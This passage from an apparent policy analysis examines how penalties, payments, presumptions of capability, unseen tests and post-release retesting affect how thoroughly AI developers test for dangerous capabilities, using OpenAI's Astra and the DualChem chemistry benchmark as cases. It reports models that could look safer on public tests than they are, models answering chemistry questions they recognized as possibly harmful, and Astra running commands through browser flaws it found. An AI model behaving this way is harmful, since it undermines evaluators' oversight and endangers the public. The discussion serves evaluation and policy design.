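|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may bury a bad result | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Penalties force it to disclose and act on a bad result | 10 | 13.6 | 28 |
| $50 million for a clean result | 10 | −35.4 | −17 |
| $50 million for a thorough search, whatever it finds | 10 | 13.6 | −22 |
| Capability presumed present until any test comes back clean | 203 | 13.6 | 28 |
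| Same presumption, but officials reject half of quick tests | 203 | 108.8 | 28 |
| Even chance that somebody finds a missed capability after release | 35 | 33.6 | 28 |

Penalties for withholding results, used alone, make thorough testing less attractive. The quick test's advantage over the thorough one grows from $4 million to $14.4 million because a developer that barely looked has little to withhold, which is the problem of strategic ignorance again. Penalties are still necessary alongside a duty to test, because otherwise a developer could be paid to test and then hide what it found.

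Paying for effort reverses the order if officials can recognize effort. Hours and computing costs are poor measures, since a developer could spend a month repeating the same prompt. Officials could instead give the testers a model that another team had trained to have a hidden ability, and record how often they found it. In the example, this would show that the quick test detects only one capability in five. A team might find planted abilities and still miss ones that arose naturally, but the exercise would identify poor testers.

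### Presuming the capability present

Among these remedies, a presumption that the model has the capability would reward a shallow test most if officials accepted one. A quick test that found no dangerous capability would save the developer almost $190 million in delay and safeguards. Because a rejection would cost the developer so much, officials would not have to catch many shallow tests. If they always accepted thorough tests, rejecting about 8 percent of quick ones would make thorough testing cheaper for the developer.

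OpenAI applied a presumption of this kind to Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, says early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

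On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. Among other things, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. If OpenAI had assumed the model lacked this capability until it had proof, it would have worked on a dangerous model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

The same default can be expensive when the evidence stays unclear. Anthropic took a similar precaution against weapons risks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Both companies adopted the presumption voluntarily and decided for themselves when they had enough doubt to apply it. A government that imposed such a presumption would have to say what evidence could overcome it. If no test result could,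 a developer would bear the cost of delay and safeguards whether it tested or not, and would have no reason to test.

### Tests that developers have not seen

After the Volkswagen scandal, American regulators told carmakers that they would add tests without describing them in advance. AI testers also have reason to keep tests secret, because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. This can make the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of ability, or safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses. When Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the questions before. The company built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

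The American testing center, CAISSI, has developed an unseen chemistry test, DualChem, with Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test contains 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate. The best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered questions even when they recognized a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

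A Scale executive said the company had kept the questions away from models so that developers could not tune their systems to them. That should make DualChem harder to game than a public quiz, but 600 questions cover only part of what a chemical weapon requires. Officials would also have to decide what score counts as dangerous before they rewarded anyone for scoring below it. Unless officials ran the models on their own computers, they would have to send the questions through the developers' systems and trust the companies not to keep them.

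Tests after release would make a shallow first test riskier for the developer. In the example, withdrawing a model from customers' products costs $500 million, and the thorough test becomes the cheapest choice once the chance of a later discovery passes 36 percent. Retesting also catches abilities that appear after an update or that testers only later learn how to elicit. But a developer may doubt that officials would withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had come to rely on. Volkswagen's regulators could refuse to approve the next year's cars, but SB 53 gives California no such power over a developer's next model.
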